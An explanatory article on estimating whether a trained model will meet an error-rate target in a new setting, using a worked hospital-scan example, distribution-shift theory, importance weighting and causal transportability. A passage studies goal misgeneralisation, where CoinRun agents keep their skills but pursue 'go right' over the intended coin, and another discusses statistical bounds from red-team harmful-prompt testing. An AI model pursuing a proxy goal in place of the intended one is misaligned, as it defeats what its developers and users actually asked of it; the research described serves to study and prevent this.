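# Predicting whether a trained model will work in settings where it has not been tested

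## What has to be estimated before deployment

Before anyone relies on a machine-learning model in a new setting, someone has to estimate how likely it is to work well enough there. Developers usually hold some examples back from training and report the share that the finished model gets wrong. This error rate is a good guide to how the model will do on further examples from the same source, but people often use the model elsewhere. For example, a hospital may buy a diagnostic tool built on another hospital's scans, or a company may open a chatbot to customers who write nothing like the people who wrote its test questions. Researchers study this problem under several names, including distribution shift, domain adaptation and out-of-distribution generalisation.

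### Distributions, error rates and the success criterion

The training distribution, P for short, is the probability distribution from which the training data and the ordinary test data came. It fixes how often each pairing of an input (a scan, say) with a correct label (ill or healthy) turns up. A setting is one place, group of users or period of use, and each setting has its own target distribution, Q. The model's error rate under P is the probability that it mislabels a fresh case from P; its error rate under Q is the same thing for a fresh case from Q. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, relates the two in one line:

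error under Q = error under P + shift term

The equation is true by definition. It is useful because it separates the error under P, which ordinary testing measures, from the shift term, which ordinary testing does not. According to Zhao, the shift term can be large because the new setting contains inputs that the training data never covered, because the correct labels follow a different rule there, or because the model learned a spurious feature. A spurious feature is a property of the input that predicts the label in the training data but not reliably elsewhere.

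An accuracy figure therefore depends on both the model and the distribution of inputs it is tested on. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) gives a toy case in which a classifier recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs, and its maker has promised the customer 90% accuracy. A tester who picks 900 cats and 100 dogs measures 94%, while one who picks 100 cats and 900 dogs measures 86%. Both calculations are correct, but the product passes only the first test. On random photographs of the two animals in Germany, which has about four cats for every three dogs, the accuracy would be 90.7%.

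The success criterion is the stated condition the model must meet in a setting, such as an error rate of at most 16%. Someone has to choose it, because measurement can't determine it. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), a proposal for statistically certifying AI systems, compares this choice to aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, which experts reached through decades of deliberation. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) lets whoever owns the workflow choose the number.

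The criterion also has to concern what people will use. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, ran a randomised trial with language models of the 2024 generation. Given a complete case description in a single prompt, the models named the right condition 95% of the time. Participants who consulted the same models in conversation did so 34% of the time, no better than people without a chatbot. Even a perfect estimate of the models' own error rate would therefore not have measured how well people did when using them. Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions*, divided the drop in accuracy into steps. Accuracy fell from 95% to 83% with patients' own wording, and then to 64% with conversation over several turns. They attribute the remaining 30 points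 to what happens once a person, rather than the model, makes the decision. They acknowledge that the sizes of the first two drops depend on the order in which the steps are taken.

### A hospital with too many shadows

Take a deliberately crude diagnostic model. Each scan either shows a shadow or does not, and the model labels every patient with a shadow ill and everyone else healthy. In the training distribution 20% of patients are ill. Of the ill, 80% show a shadow; of the healthy, 10% do. Among 1,000 such patients the counts are:

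| | Shadow | No shadow | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ill | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Healthy | 80 | 720 | 800 |
| Total | 240 | 760 | 1,000 |

The model misses 40 ill patients and raises 80 false alarms, so its error rate under P is 12%. Two thirds of the patients with a shadow are ill, compared with about 5% of those without one.

A new hospital wants to use the model and will accept an error rate of at most 16%, which allows only four more points of error. Nobody has yet compared the model's output with confirmed diagnoses there. The evaluator knows only that 45% of the hospital's scans show a shadow, compared with 24% in training.

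### Success across many settings

Suppose the vendor sells to ten hospitals, and the model's error rate is 10% at nine of them and 40% at the tenth. If the limit is 16%, whether the model "succeeds across the hospitals" depends on what the phrase means. The model succeeds if the mean error rate across hospitals must be within the limit, since the mean is 13%. It fails if every hospital must be within the limit. It succeeds if at least 90% of hospitals must be, since exactly nine of the ten are.

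A model's average error rate across hospitals depends on how each hospital is weighted. Suppose the error rate is 10% at nine hospitals and 40% at a tenth. Counting each hospital once gives an average of 13%, but if the tenth hospital treats half of all the patients, the error rate per patient is 25%. An average can also be a poor guide to the next hospital. *Diagnostic Performance of Machine Learning for Systemic Lupus Erythematosus* pooled nine studies that had tested lupus-detecting models on outside data. The models caught 90% of lupus patients on average, with a 95% confidence interval of 77% to 96%. The 95% prediction interval, the range in which the result of one further study should fall, ran from 32% to 99%. Part of that spread comes from differences between the models, not the places, because the studies tested different models.

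Someone has to specify which settings count before anyone can estimate whether a model will succeed in all of them. Zhao points out that a set that is too wide includes settings with arbitrary labels, where no model could succeed, while one that is too narrow may leave out the change that matters. Engineers of self-driving vehicles specify the settings with an operational design domain, a description of the conditions (weather, geography, time of day, type of road) in which the system has to work. Wiesbrock, who works on automatic trains, wants the description to include how often each condition occurs, because nobody can assemble a representative test without knowing the frequencies.

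Eastwood, Robey and colleagues (2022) argue for the remaining reading, success in at least a stated share of settings, in *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization*. They object that a model with a good average can do badly in a large part of the possible settings, and that a model built for the worst case gives up too much to guard against settings that will hardly ever occur. So they treat hospitals as draws from a population of possible hospitals and require the error rate at a randomly drawn hospital to be below a limit with a stated probability. Raising that probability to 100% brings back the worst case. This reading suits a vendor or a regulator better than a patient at a hospital where the model fails.

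### How a new setting can differ

Forecasting any of these quantities requires some idea of what has changed. Researchers usually classify changes by which part of the distribution shifts, and the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) illustrates this with everyday examples.

- **Covariate shift**: the mix of inputs changes while the probability of each label given the input stays the same. A classifier learns cats and dogs from photographs and then has to sort cartoons. A cat is still a cat, but the pictures are new. (They are so new that they also violate overlap, the condition that every kind of input found in the target occurs in the training distribution too.)
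- **Label shift**: the mix of labels changes while the inputs typical of each label stay the same. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (2019) uses a disease outbreak: more of the people at the clinic are ill, and the illness produces the same symptoms as before.
- **Concept shift**: the probability of a label given the input changes. Americans in different regions have different names for the same soft drink, so the right answer depends on where the question comes up.

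Label shift normally also changes the probability of the label given the input. During an outbreak, for example, a cough becomes stronger evidence of the disease. To keep concept shift separate, *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift* (2022) requires that either the mix of inputs or the mix of labels stay fixed. It calls any shift that fits none of its definitions "other shift".

Differences between real hospitals may not be pure label shift. *Default-threshold operating-point validation of a commercial chest radiograph AI system* tested one product at four centres, where the share of patients with fluid around the lungs ranged from 4.3% to 32.9%. Under label shift alone, the product would have caught the same proportion of those patients at every centre, but the proportion ranged from 69% to 91%. Chance may account for some of the gap, because one centre had only 13 such patients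 and the study reports the differences between centres only descriptively.

In the shadow example, the share of scans with shadows could rise because more patients are ill, or because the mix of scans has changed while a patient with a shadow is just as likely to be ill as before. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) notes that we cannot distinguish label shift from covariate shift without target labels, so the example has no unique answer.

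### What the evaluator has to go on

Labelled training data are almost always available. What else the evaluator holds varies a good deal, and it decides which methods are open.

| Evidence | In the shadow example |
|---|---|
| Labelled training data | The table of 1,000 patients and the 12% error rate |
| Unlabelled target data: inputs from the new setting without their correct answers | The new hospital's scans, 45% of them with a shadow |
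| Results from other settings | Error rates at hospitals that already use the model |
| A simulator | Artificial patients whose true condition the evaluator sets |
| None of the last three | The 12%, and opinions about how hospitals differ |

An evaluator with unlabelled data from the target setting can at least measure how the inputs differ from those in training. *Learning to Evaluate* (2026) addresses a hard version of this case, in which the evaluator must estimate an unfamiliar model's performance on unlabelled data without modifying it. An evaluator with only results from other settings must work out what stayed stable across them and hope that it stays stable in the target setting.

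Any of this evidence can mislead, including the training data. *Dive into Deep Learning* describes a startup that wanted to develop a blood test for a disease of older men. Blood from healthy older men was hard to get, so the company used university students as its healthy group. A classifier could have separated the two groups almost perfectly by age, hormone levels or diet, and it would have done just as well on test data collected the same way. The book also describes a company that trained a roadside detector partly on simulated images from a game engine. The detector did very well on test images from the engine but failed badly in a real car, because the engine had drawn every roadside with the same texture and the detector had learned to recognize that texture.

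### When direct testing is enough

All of this evidence is a substitute for labelled cases from the target distribution. An evaluator who has those cases, and a model that no longer changes, can measure performance on them directly and does not need a theory of distribution shift.

If a model's failure rate in the setting is p, it passes n independent test cases from Q with probability (1 − p)^n. For a small number δ, such as 5%, this probability equals δ when p = 1 − δ^(1/n). Any higher failure rate would make passing every test less probable than δ, so an evaluator who sees no failures can state with confidence 1 − δ that the failure rate is at most 1 − δ^(1/n). At 95% confidence this bound is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The confidence level means that the procedure gives too low a bound in at most a fraction δ of repetitions. It is not the probability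 that this particular model's failure rate is within the bound, which also depends on what the evaluator believed about the model before the test.

Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, derived the formula for small drug trials. If none of seven patients loses hearing, for example, the rate of hearing loss is below 31% with 90% confidence. AI evaluators now use the formula too. *CORE-RL* (2026), which tests policies trained by trial and error, needs about 45 episodes without a failure to show that the failure rate is below 5% with 90% confidence. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies it to prompts designed to draw harmful output from a model. If none of 520 prompts produces a harmful answer, the rate is below 0.57% with 95% confidence. Showing that it is below 0.1% with the same confidence takes about 2,995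 prompts without a harmful answer.

At the new hospital, 18 correct diagnoses in a row would establish with 95% confidence that the model's error rate is below 16%. But a model whose true error rate is still 12% would diagnose 18 patients in a row correctly only about one time in ten. The general version of the bound is more useful here because it allows for errors. If the model made 30 errors in 250 patients, which is 12%, the 95% upper limit would be just under 16%. A few hundred confirmed diagnoses would be enough, if the hospital had them and could wait for them.

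The precision of an estimate also depends on how independent the test prompts are. Kaur notes that evaluators often write prompts as variations on a few templates, so the answers within each family of prompts tend to agree. If each family has ten prompts and their answers have a correlation of 0.1, 520 prompts provide about as much information as 274 independent ones. Reusing a test set can also bias the estimate. Once developers have used the set to choose among models, the chosen model's score on it is no longer an unbiased estimate of its performance.

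When the tests come from P and the use from Q, the clean run still has probability (1 − p)^n and the bound on p still holds, but p is now the failure rate under P. The evaluator can no longer read it as the failure rate in use. Suppose that the model always fails on one kind of scan, which makes up one in 100,000 scans in training and half of the scans at a new hospital. A run of 3,000 tests from P would miss the problem 97 times in 100 and would yield an upper bound of 0.1%, but the error rate at the hospital would be at least 50%. Kaur argues more generally that without an assumption linking the two distributions, a clean result on one puts no upper limit on the failure rate under the other, however large n is.

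For AI safety tests, the gap between the test and deployment distributions can be measured. Kaur compared two public sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user queries and found that the prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the queries. The queries were ordinary traffic, so the comparison does not show how closely the test prompts resemble real attacks.

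## Why training data cannot settle the question

The evaluator at the new hospital has the full table of training patients and knows that 45% of the new scans show a shadow. To calculate the model's error rate at the hospital from these facts, the evaluator must assume something about how the hospital's patients differ from those in training. Two standard assumptions give error rates on opposite sides of the 16% limit.

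### Two error rates from the same data

Suppose the change is a label shift, so that 80% of the ill and 10% of the healthy show a shadow, as in training. If π is the share of patients who are ill, the share of scans with a shadow is 0.8π + 0.1(1 − π). This has to equal 0.45, which makes π = 0.5. Among 1,000 new patients the counts are:

| Label shift | Shadow | No shadow | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
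| Ill | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| Healthy | 50 | 450 | 500 |
| Total | 450 | 550 | 1,000 |

The model misses 100 ill patients and raises 50 false alarms. Its error rate is 15%, and it passes.

Now suppose the change is a covariate shift, so that two thirds of patients with a shadow are still ill, and so is one in 19 of those without. The counts, rounded to whole patients, become:

| Covariate shift | Shadow | No shadow | Total |
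|---|---|---|---|
| Ill | 300 | 29 | 329 |
| Healthy | 150 | 521 | 671 |
| Total | 450 | 550 | 1,000 |

Here the model misses 29 ill patients and raises 150 false alarms. Its error rate is 17.9%, and it fails.

The evaluator has the same data in both cases. More unlabelled scans would make the 45% estimate more precise but would not show which table is correct. Knowing how common the disease is at the hospital would help more, because half the patients are ill in one table and a third in the other. But even this would not be enough without a further assumption. If the evaluator knows that half the patients are ill and assumes nothing else, the model's error rate could be anywhere from 5% to 95%, depending on how many of the ill patients have a shadow.

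With no restriction on concept shift, the training table and the new scans are consistent with every possible error rate. Let a be the probability of illness for a new patient with a shadow, and b the probability for one without. The error rate is 0.45(1 − a) + 0.55b. It is 0% if everyone with a shadow is ill and nobody else is, and 100% if the reverse is true. Other values of a and b give every rate in between. A doctor would dismiss the 100% case at once, but would be using knowledge of lungs and shadows that is in neither the training table nor the new scans.

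### When the error rate is identifiable

*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves a general limit on predicting a model's accuracy in a new setting, called the target. The proof assumes that the evaluator knows the exact distribution of the training data, including labels, and the exact distribution of inputs in the target, which is more than any real evaluator knows. The model's target accuracy is identifiable if these facts and the evaluator's assumptions determine it uniquely. For an arbitrary classifier, it is identifiable if and only if the probability of each label given each input in the target is also identifiable.

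If only one set of label probabilities is possible, the evaluator can calculate any classifier's error rate by averaging over the target inputs. Suppose instead that two sets, A and B, both fit everything the evaluator knows but differ on some inputs that occur in the target. Take a classifier that answers "healthy" wherever illness is more probable under A than under B, and "ill" wherever it is less probable. On all of those inputs, the classifier is wrong more often if A is true, so its overall error rate is higher under A. The evaluator has the same information in either case, so no calculation from that information can give the correct error rate in both.

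The theorem covers arbitrary classifiers, so it may not hold for a particular one. For example, a model that labels every patient healthy has an error rate equal to the share of patients who are ill. An evaluator who knows that share therefore knows the error rate without knowing which patients are ill, but few models worth deploying are simple enough for this to work.

It follows that no single method of estimating accuracy works for every kind of shift. Garg and colleagues illustrate this with inputs drawn from two overlapping bell curves, one for each label, where a method that is right under covariate shift is wrong under label shift, and vice versa. They state that every classifier has different error rates under these two assumptions. This is slightly too strong, because the last step of their derivation has a wrong sign. If the two labels are equally common in training, a cut-off midway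 between the curves has the same error rate under both assumptions. Their conclusion still holds, because it requires only one classifier whose error rates differ, and the shadow model is such a classifier.

### Inputs that never occurred in training

Under covariate shift, label probabilities carry over to a new setting only for inputs like those in the training data. Suppose 5% of another hospital's scans come from children, while the training data contained only adults. The hospital's adult patients match the training distribution, and the model's error rate on them is 12%. Its error rate on children could be anything from 0% to 100%, so its overall error rate lies between 11.4% and 16.4%, and could be above or below the limit of 16%. Assuming covariate shift does not narrow this range, because the training data do not show how likely illness is in children. To conclude that the model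 meets the limit, the evaluator would still have to make the weak assumption that it gets at least 8% of the children right.

A hospital might hope to avoid the problem by having the vendor retrain the model with the hospital's own unlabelled scans. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, asked when any learning algorithm could do this successfully. The algorithm receives labelled cases from the training distribution and unlabelled cases from the target, in any quantity. It has to return a rule that does nearly as well on the target as the best rule in some chosen family. They examined three assumptions:

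- **Similar inputs**: the two distributions give nearly the same probability to every region of inputs on which two rules in the family disagree.
- **A shared good rule**: some rule in the family has a low error rate in both places.
- **Covariate shift**, as defined above.

"Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation" proves that covariate shift combined with either similar inputs or a shared good rule is not enough to guarantee low error in the target setting. For each pair of assumptions, the paper constructs distributions on which every algorithm can fail, whatever the sample size. Some labelling of the target satisfies both assumptions but, with probability at least one half, gives the algorithm's rule an error rate of at least 50%. Earlier work had shown that similar inputs and a shared good rule are enough together, so adding covariate shift to that pair is unnecessary.

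The construction for similar inputs can be pictured as a thousand numbered points along a line. The training cases sit on the odd-numbered points and are all healthy, while the target cases sit on the even-numbered points. Any stretch of the line contains almost the same share of the training cases as of the target cases, so the inputs are similar. Covariate shift holds trivially because no point occurs in both distributions, so none can change its label probabilities between them. But the target cases could be all healthy or all ill. Whatever rule an algorithm returns, its error rates on the target cases under those two possibilities add up to 100%, so at least one of them is 50% or more.

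A variation shows why it is not enough for some rule in the family to work well on both training and target patients. On some scale of measurement, the training patients in the lowest 97% are ill, the next 2% are healthy and the top 1% are ill. Each rule in the family classifies everyone below a cut-off as ill and everyone above it as healthy. A cut-off at 97% is wrong about only 1% of training patients, and one at the very top about only 2%. Now suppose all the target patients fall in the top 1%, again in the gaps between training points. If they are healthy, the cut-off at 97% works well for both groups; if they are ill, the cut-off at the top does. The data don't show whether the target patients are healthy or ill, so they can't show which cut-off to use.

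Two patients with nearly identical scans usually have the same diagnosis. Theorists have added that assumption, usually as a limit on how fast the label can change with the input. *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory* (Redko, Morvant and colleagues, 2020) gives a guarantee for an algorithm that copies the label of the most similar training case. The guarantee requires covariate shift, a limit on how fast labels change, and a stronger form of overlap in which every region is at least some fixed fraction as common in training as in the target. But the required number of training cases grows exponentially with the number of measurements per patient. With ten measurements, a fraction of one half and a smoothness constant of 1, guaranteeing an error rate of at most 10% with 90% confidence requires more than 10^37 cases. That number is sufficient rather than necessary, and real algorithms may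 need far fewer, but no hospital can collect enough cases to use the guarantee.

Redko and colleagues also report a result by Ben-David and Urner for a case in which every target patient has the same diagnosis and every input is at least half as common in training as in the target. One labelled target patient would be enough to identify the diagnosis. Without one, no algorithm can reliably identify it from labelled training cases and unlabelled target cases unless the total number of cases grows with the square root of the number of possible inputs. With a trillion possible inputs, and the same 10% error and 90% confidence, that means about 775,000 cases.

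### Models that agree on the test set and differ elsewhere

Training data may not determine which model a developer gets. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller et al., 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it can return many different models that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution.

In a simple model of an epidemic, infections initially grow at the rate β − 1/D, where β is the rate at which an infected person infects others and D is the number of days that person stays infectious. Early case counts therefore determine β − 1/D, but not β or D separately. Both β = 0.3 with D = 10 and β = 0.7 with D = 2 give a growth rate of 0.2 per day and fit the early counts equally well. But the first pair gives a peak of 30% of the population infected, and the second gives under 5%. The fitting procedure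 returns one pair or the other depending on where its search happens to start.

A neural network's training also depends on a random seed, which sets the initial weights and often the order of the training examples. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, then a standard image classifier, that differed only in the seed. On ordinary test images the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.11 points between copies. The researchers then ran stress tests, which use inputs chosen to probe a particular behaviour. On heavily pixelated versions of the same images, mean accuracy was 19.7% and the standard deviation was 2.4 points, more than twenty times as large. A copy's accuracy on ordinary images did little to predict its accuracy on the stress tests. A larger classifier with much more pre-training averaged 55.5% on pixelated images and varied less between copies.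 On low-contrast images it was also more accurate than ResNet-50, but its copies varied more than ResNet-50's did.

Another of their experiments used 100 copies of BERT, a language model from 2018, trained to judge how similar two sentences are. The copies came from five pre-trained models, each given further training 20 separate times. Every copy's similarity scores had a correlation of between 0.87 and 0.90 with human ratings. The researchers then compared how strongly each copy associated professions with men or women against American employment statistics. That correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, so copies with almost the same test score relied on gender to very different degrees. In another experiment, the performance of ten models for reading retinal scans also varied more on images from a type of camera absent from their training data than on the standard test set.

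Underspecification differs from the case where a spurious feature improves accuracy on the training distribution. Doctors often draw ink marks around skin lesions that worry them, and a classifier trained on such photographs gains accuracy by using the ink. Every copy would tend to fail in the same way once the ink is gone. With underspecification, some copies may be fine, but the ordinary test score does not identify them. In *Predicting is not Understanding*, Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022) likewise conclude from a formal definition that, without further assumptions, accuracy on the training distribution does not reliably identify the model that will do best elsewhere. They trained three models to answer questions about pictures and pushed them to use different visual features. The models gave identical answers to most training and validation questions while relying on different parts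 of the picture.

Newer studies of language models have mixed results. *PolyPythias* (2025) added 45 pre-training runs to five existing ones, for models with 14 million to 410 million parameters. Training went much the same way across random seeds, apart from a few outlier runs. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the probabilities that differently seeded models give to the next token (a word or piece of a word). Late in training, larger models became more alike again, but smaller ones never did. Models also agreed more on frequent words than on rare ones, so differences between seeds may matter more when users write about unusual things.

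Benchmark scores can still depend heavily on the seed. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports that accuracy on many benchmarks varied greatly across eight seeds for models with 1.3 billion parameters, even when the order of the training data stayed the same. The models' average success at predicting text was relatively stable. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), three seeds gave average scores between 54.0 and 54.5 across a set of tasks, but differed by 1.6 points on a test of grammar. An extra stage of training raised the average by 1.7 to 1.9 points for every seed, but its effect on grammar ranged from −0.3 to +0.9. Larger models may well be less sensitive to the seed, but these four studies do not establish this for stress tests like those D'Amour and colleagues ran, and none of them retrains a leading commercial model.

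### Skill that carries over without the intended goal

Comparing models trained with different random seeds reveals an ambiguity only if the models resolve it differently. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) found a failure that was consistent across seeds. They trained agents by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect reward. In the video game CoinRun, an agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, its only source of reward. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers put it in random places, the agent still got past the obstacles competently but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

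In goal misgeneralisation, an agent keeps its skills in a new environment but behaves as if it were pursuing a different reward. This can happen when another goal matches the intended one in training but not in the new environment. "Reach the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward in every training level, just as label shift and covariate shift are both consistent with the same scans.

In another experiment, the agent learned to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze. The researchers then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went to the gem 89% of the time, so it had generalised by colour rather than shape. Nothing in training made shape the right answer, so the designers would have had to choose shape themselves and vary the training mazes to reflect that choice.

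A success rate can make this kind of failure look like partial success, because an agent that runs to the right will often hit the coin by accident. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent picked up the randomly placed coin in 59.1% of levels, but a baseline agent did so in 55.5%. The paper suggests that the standard agent may have done slightly better only because it was better at avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends.

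More varied training helped. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level could find it anywhere in the level. In a maze where the goal was a piece of cheese, however, Langosco and colleagues had to spread the cheese over a large region before the agent stopped using location as a guide. Developers also have to identify which features to vary. The CoinRun agents had already trained on widely varied levels, but the coin had been at the end of every one.

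### If real shifts are limited

A good objection to the impossibility results is that they allow for every conceivable shift, while real hospitals differ in far fewer ways. The people who proved the theorems accept much of this. Ben-David and colleagues write that domain adaptation clearly works in practice. Garg and colleagues proposed an estimation method based on the model's confidence that was two to four times as accurate as earlier methods across a range of benchmark shifts, though they add that it must fail on some others. The theorems are therefore compatible with estimates that are usually good. But they imply that a method's good record depends on something about the shifts in that record, which the next hospital may not share.

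Anyone who makes this reply has to state the limits on the shift and show that they are tight enough for the decision. The limits don't have to determine a single error rate. The hospital can go ahead if the model's error rate stays within 16% under every shift they allow. In the shadow example, an assumption of label shift that is only nearly true may not be enough. Suppose the share of ill patients has changed, as under label shift, but 12% of healthy patients now show a shadow instead of 10%. The 45% figure then fits a hospital where 48.5% of patients are ill, and the error rate is 15.9%. If 13% of healthy patients show a shadow, the error rate is 16.3%, which is too high.

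The evaluator also needs evidence that the new setting falls within the limits. Unlabelled data can sometimes rule out an assumption. Under exact label shift, the share of scans with a shadow must lie between 10% and 80%, so a share of 90% at the new hospital would have ruled it out. The actual share of 45% is consistent with both label shift and covariate shift, so the evaluator needs other evidence, such as a few confirmed diagnoses, regularities seen across other hospitals, or medical knowledge.

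Ben-David and colleagues argue that a useful assumption should be precise, strong enough to support a guarantee, and possible for an expert in the subject to judge true or false. Their impression in 2010 was that very few assumptions in use met all three requirements. A radiologist can form a view on whether illness looks the same on the new hospital's scans by asking whether the hospital uses similar machines and sees patients at a similar stage of the disease. It is much harder to see how they would judge whether some rule in a given family has a low error rate in both places.

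## Assuming that part of the relationship stays the same

An evaluator can use training data to learn about a model's performance at a new hospital by assuming that some part of the relationship between inputs and labels is the same there. The usual method is importance weighting, which counts some labelled training cases more than others so that the weighted cases resemble the new hospital's patients. Covariate shift and label shift require different weights, so the same table of 1,000 patients can give an error rate of 17.9% or 15%, depending on which one the evaluator assumes.

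### Weighting by inputs

Let e(x) be the probability that the model mislabels a case with input x. Under covariate shift, e(x) is the same in both places because the label probabilities are. If p(x) and q(x) are the probabilities of input x in the training and target distributions, the error rate in the target is

Σ q(x) e(x) = Σ p(x) × [q(x)/p(x)] × e(x)

The right-hand side is an average over the training distribution, with each case weighted by q(x)/p(x). To estimate it, the evaluator adds up the weights of the training cases that the model got wrong and divides by the total number of training cases. The formula requires overlap, because an input with p(x) = 0 has no finite weight.

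At the new hospital, a scan with a shadow gets a weight of 0.45/0.24 = 1.875, and a scan without one gets a weight of 0.55/0.76 = 0.724. All 80 of the model's false alarms are on scans with a shadow, and all 40 of its misses are on scans without one. The weighted errors therefore total 80 × 1.875 + 40 × 0.724 = 179 per 1,000, or 17.9%.

Real scans have too many pixels for anyone to count how often each image occurs, so evaluators usually train a second classifier to tell target inputs from training inputs. If it sees equal numbers of both and gives an input the probability c of coming from the target, the weight is c/(1 − c). For a scan with a shadow, c should be 0.45/(0.45 + 0.24), or about 65%, which gives 1.875 again. With real images, errors in this classifier's probabilities lead to errors in the weights.

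### Weighting by labels

Under label shift, each label has its own weight, q(y)/p(y), but the evaluator has no target labels from which to calculate q(y). *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) shows how to estimate the weights from the model's predictions. If illness looks the same at both hospitals, the model is equally likely to recognise an ill patient at either. Its confusion matrix, the table of predicted against true labels in the training setting, then determines how its predictions change when the mix of labels changes.

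In training, the model correctly labels 16% of all patients ill and wrongly labels another 8% ill. It wrongly labels 4% healthy and correctly labels 72% healthy. At the new hospital it labels 45% of patients ill and 55% healthy, so the weights have to satisfy

0.16 × w(ill) + 0.08 × w(healthy) = 0.45

0.04 × w(ill) + 0.72 × w(healthy) = 0.55

The solution is w(ill) = 2.5 and w(healthy) = 0.625. With these weights, the 40 misses and 80 false alarms become 40 × 2.5 + 80 × 0.625 = 150 errors per 1,000, or 15%.

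The method suits images well because the number of equations depends on the number of labels, not the size of the images. It also works with a biased or inaccurate model, as long as the equations have a unique solution. They would not if the model labelled the same fraction of ill and healthy patients as ill. Lipton and colleagues prove a bound on the error in the estimated weights. The bound grows as the true weights get larger and as the model gets worse at separating the labels. In their tests on handwritten digits, the method estimated the weights more accurately than an earlier one that matched the inputs directly and could not handle more than about 8,000 examples. However, the researchers had changed the mix of digits themselves, so the label shift assumption was guaranteed to hold.

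Knowing whether the label causes the input or the input causes the label can help in choosing between the two kinds of weight. Label shift is a natural assumption when the label causes the input, as a disease causes a shadow, and only the disease's frequency changes. Covariate shift is more natural when the input causes the label. Lipton and colleagues warn that neither holds if an unobserved factor affects both. At the new hospital, for example, smoking might both cause the disease and leave harmless scars that look like shadows.

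### What large weights cost

When a few cases have large weights, the estimate depends mostly on those few. A standard formula from survey statistics measures the loss:

effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

For the covariate weights, the sum is 240 × 1.875 + 760 × 0.724 = 1,000, and the sum of squares is 240 × 1.875² + 760 × 0.724² = 1,242. The 1,000 labelled cases are therefore equivalent to about 805 cases drawn directly from the new hospital. For the label weights, the equivalent is 640 cases, which doesn't account for the error in estimating the weights.

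These figures are rules of thumb, because the formula does not account for which cases the model gets wrong. Most of the model's errors occur on scans with shadows, which have the larger covariate weight, so the 1,000 cases have an effective sample size closer to 710 for estimating its error rate. The 95% margin of error is about 2.8 points. Even if covariate shift is certain and the 45% figure is exact, an estimate of 17.9% does not quite rule out a true error rate below 16%.

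Poor overlap makes the estimate much more unreliable. Suppose one of the 1,000 training scans came from a portable scanner, while another hospital makes 40% of its scans on one. That scan has a weight of 0.4/0.001 = 400 and the others have weights of about 0.6, so the effective sample size is six. If the model's error rate on the other 999 scans is 12%, the estimate for the hospital is 7.2% if the model got the portable scan right and 47.2% if it got it wrong.

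If the sample had no portable scans, the formula would also return 7.2%, because it would count 40% of the hospital's scans as correct. Checking the weights can reveal this error, since they should average about 1 and here would average 0.6.

Many evaluators cap the weights. With a cap of 5, and the weights rescaled to average 1, the estimate would be 11.9% or 12.7%, depending on the portable scan. This estimate is much steadier because it gives almost no weight to portable scans, so it doesn't help a hospital that makes 40% of its scans on portable machines.

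### Deciding with a causal diagram

Sometimes the hospital wants to know how the model will affect its doctors' diagnoses, and the evidence is an experiment run elsewhere. Pearl and Bareinboim (2015), in *External Validity*, study when the result of such an experiment carries over to a population where researchers can observe but not run experiments. They start from a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. An extra node, S, points to every variable whose mechanism may differ between the two populations. If S does not point to a variable, they assume that variable's mechanism is the same in both.

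Suppose a trial at the first hospital showed the model's output to doctors for a random half of patients. Let x be whether the doctor saw the output, y a correct diagnosis and z the patient's age group. The notation do(x) means that someone set x, as in an experiment, and did not merely observe it. The invented results are:

| | Under 65 | 65 and over | Trial hospital, 80% under 65 | New hospital, 30% under 65 |
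|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output shown | 90% | 70% | 86% | 76% |
| Output not shown | 84% | 74% | 82% | 77% |

If the hospitals differ only in their patients' ages, S has a single arrow, to z. Age-specific results are then the same at both hospitals, and showing a doctor the output cannot change anyone's age. With an asterisk for the new hospital, these two facts give

P\*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) P\*(z)

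The first factor comes from the trial and the second from the new hospital's records. When doctors at the new hospital see the output, their accuracy is 0.3 × 90% + 0.7 × 70% = 76%. Without it, their accuracy is 77%, so the tool would lower accuracy there by one point, even though it raised accuracy by four points in the trial.

*The Do-Calculus Revisited* (2012) gives a general rule for when an evaluator can compute the target quantity. The evaluator rewrites it using the do-calculus, a set of rules for manipulating expressions that contain do(x), and can compute it if some rewriting leaves S only in terms without a "do". The evaluator can get those terms by observing the new population and the rest from the experiment. For causal effects, *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (2013) provides a procedure for deciding whether such a rewriting exists for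 any diagram. If S also pointed to the diagnosis, perhaps because the new hospital's doctors trust software less, the trial could not supply the answer, and neither could observation, because nobody there has used the model yet.

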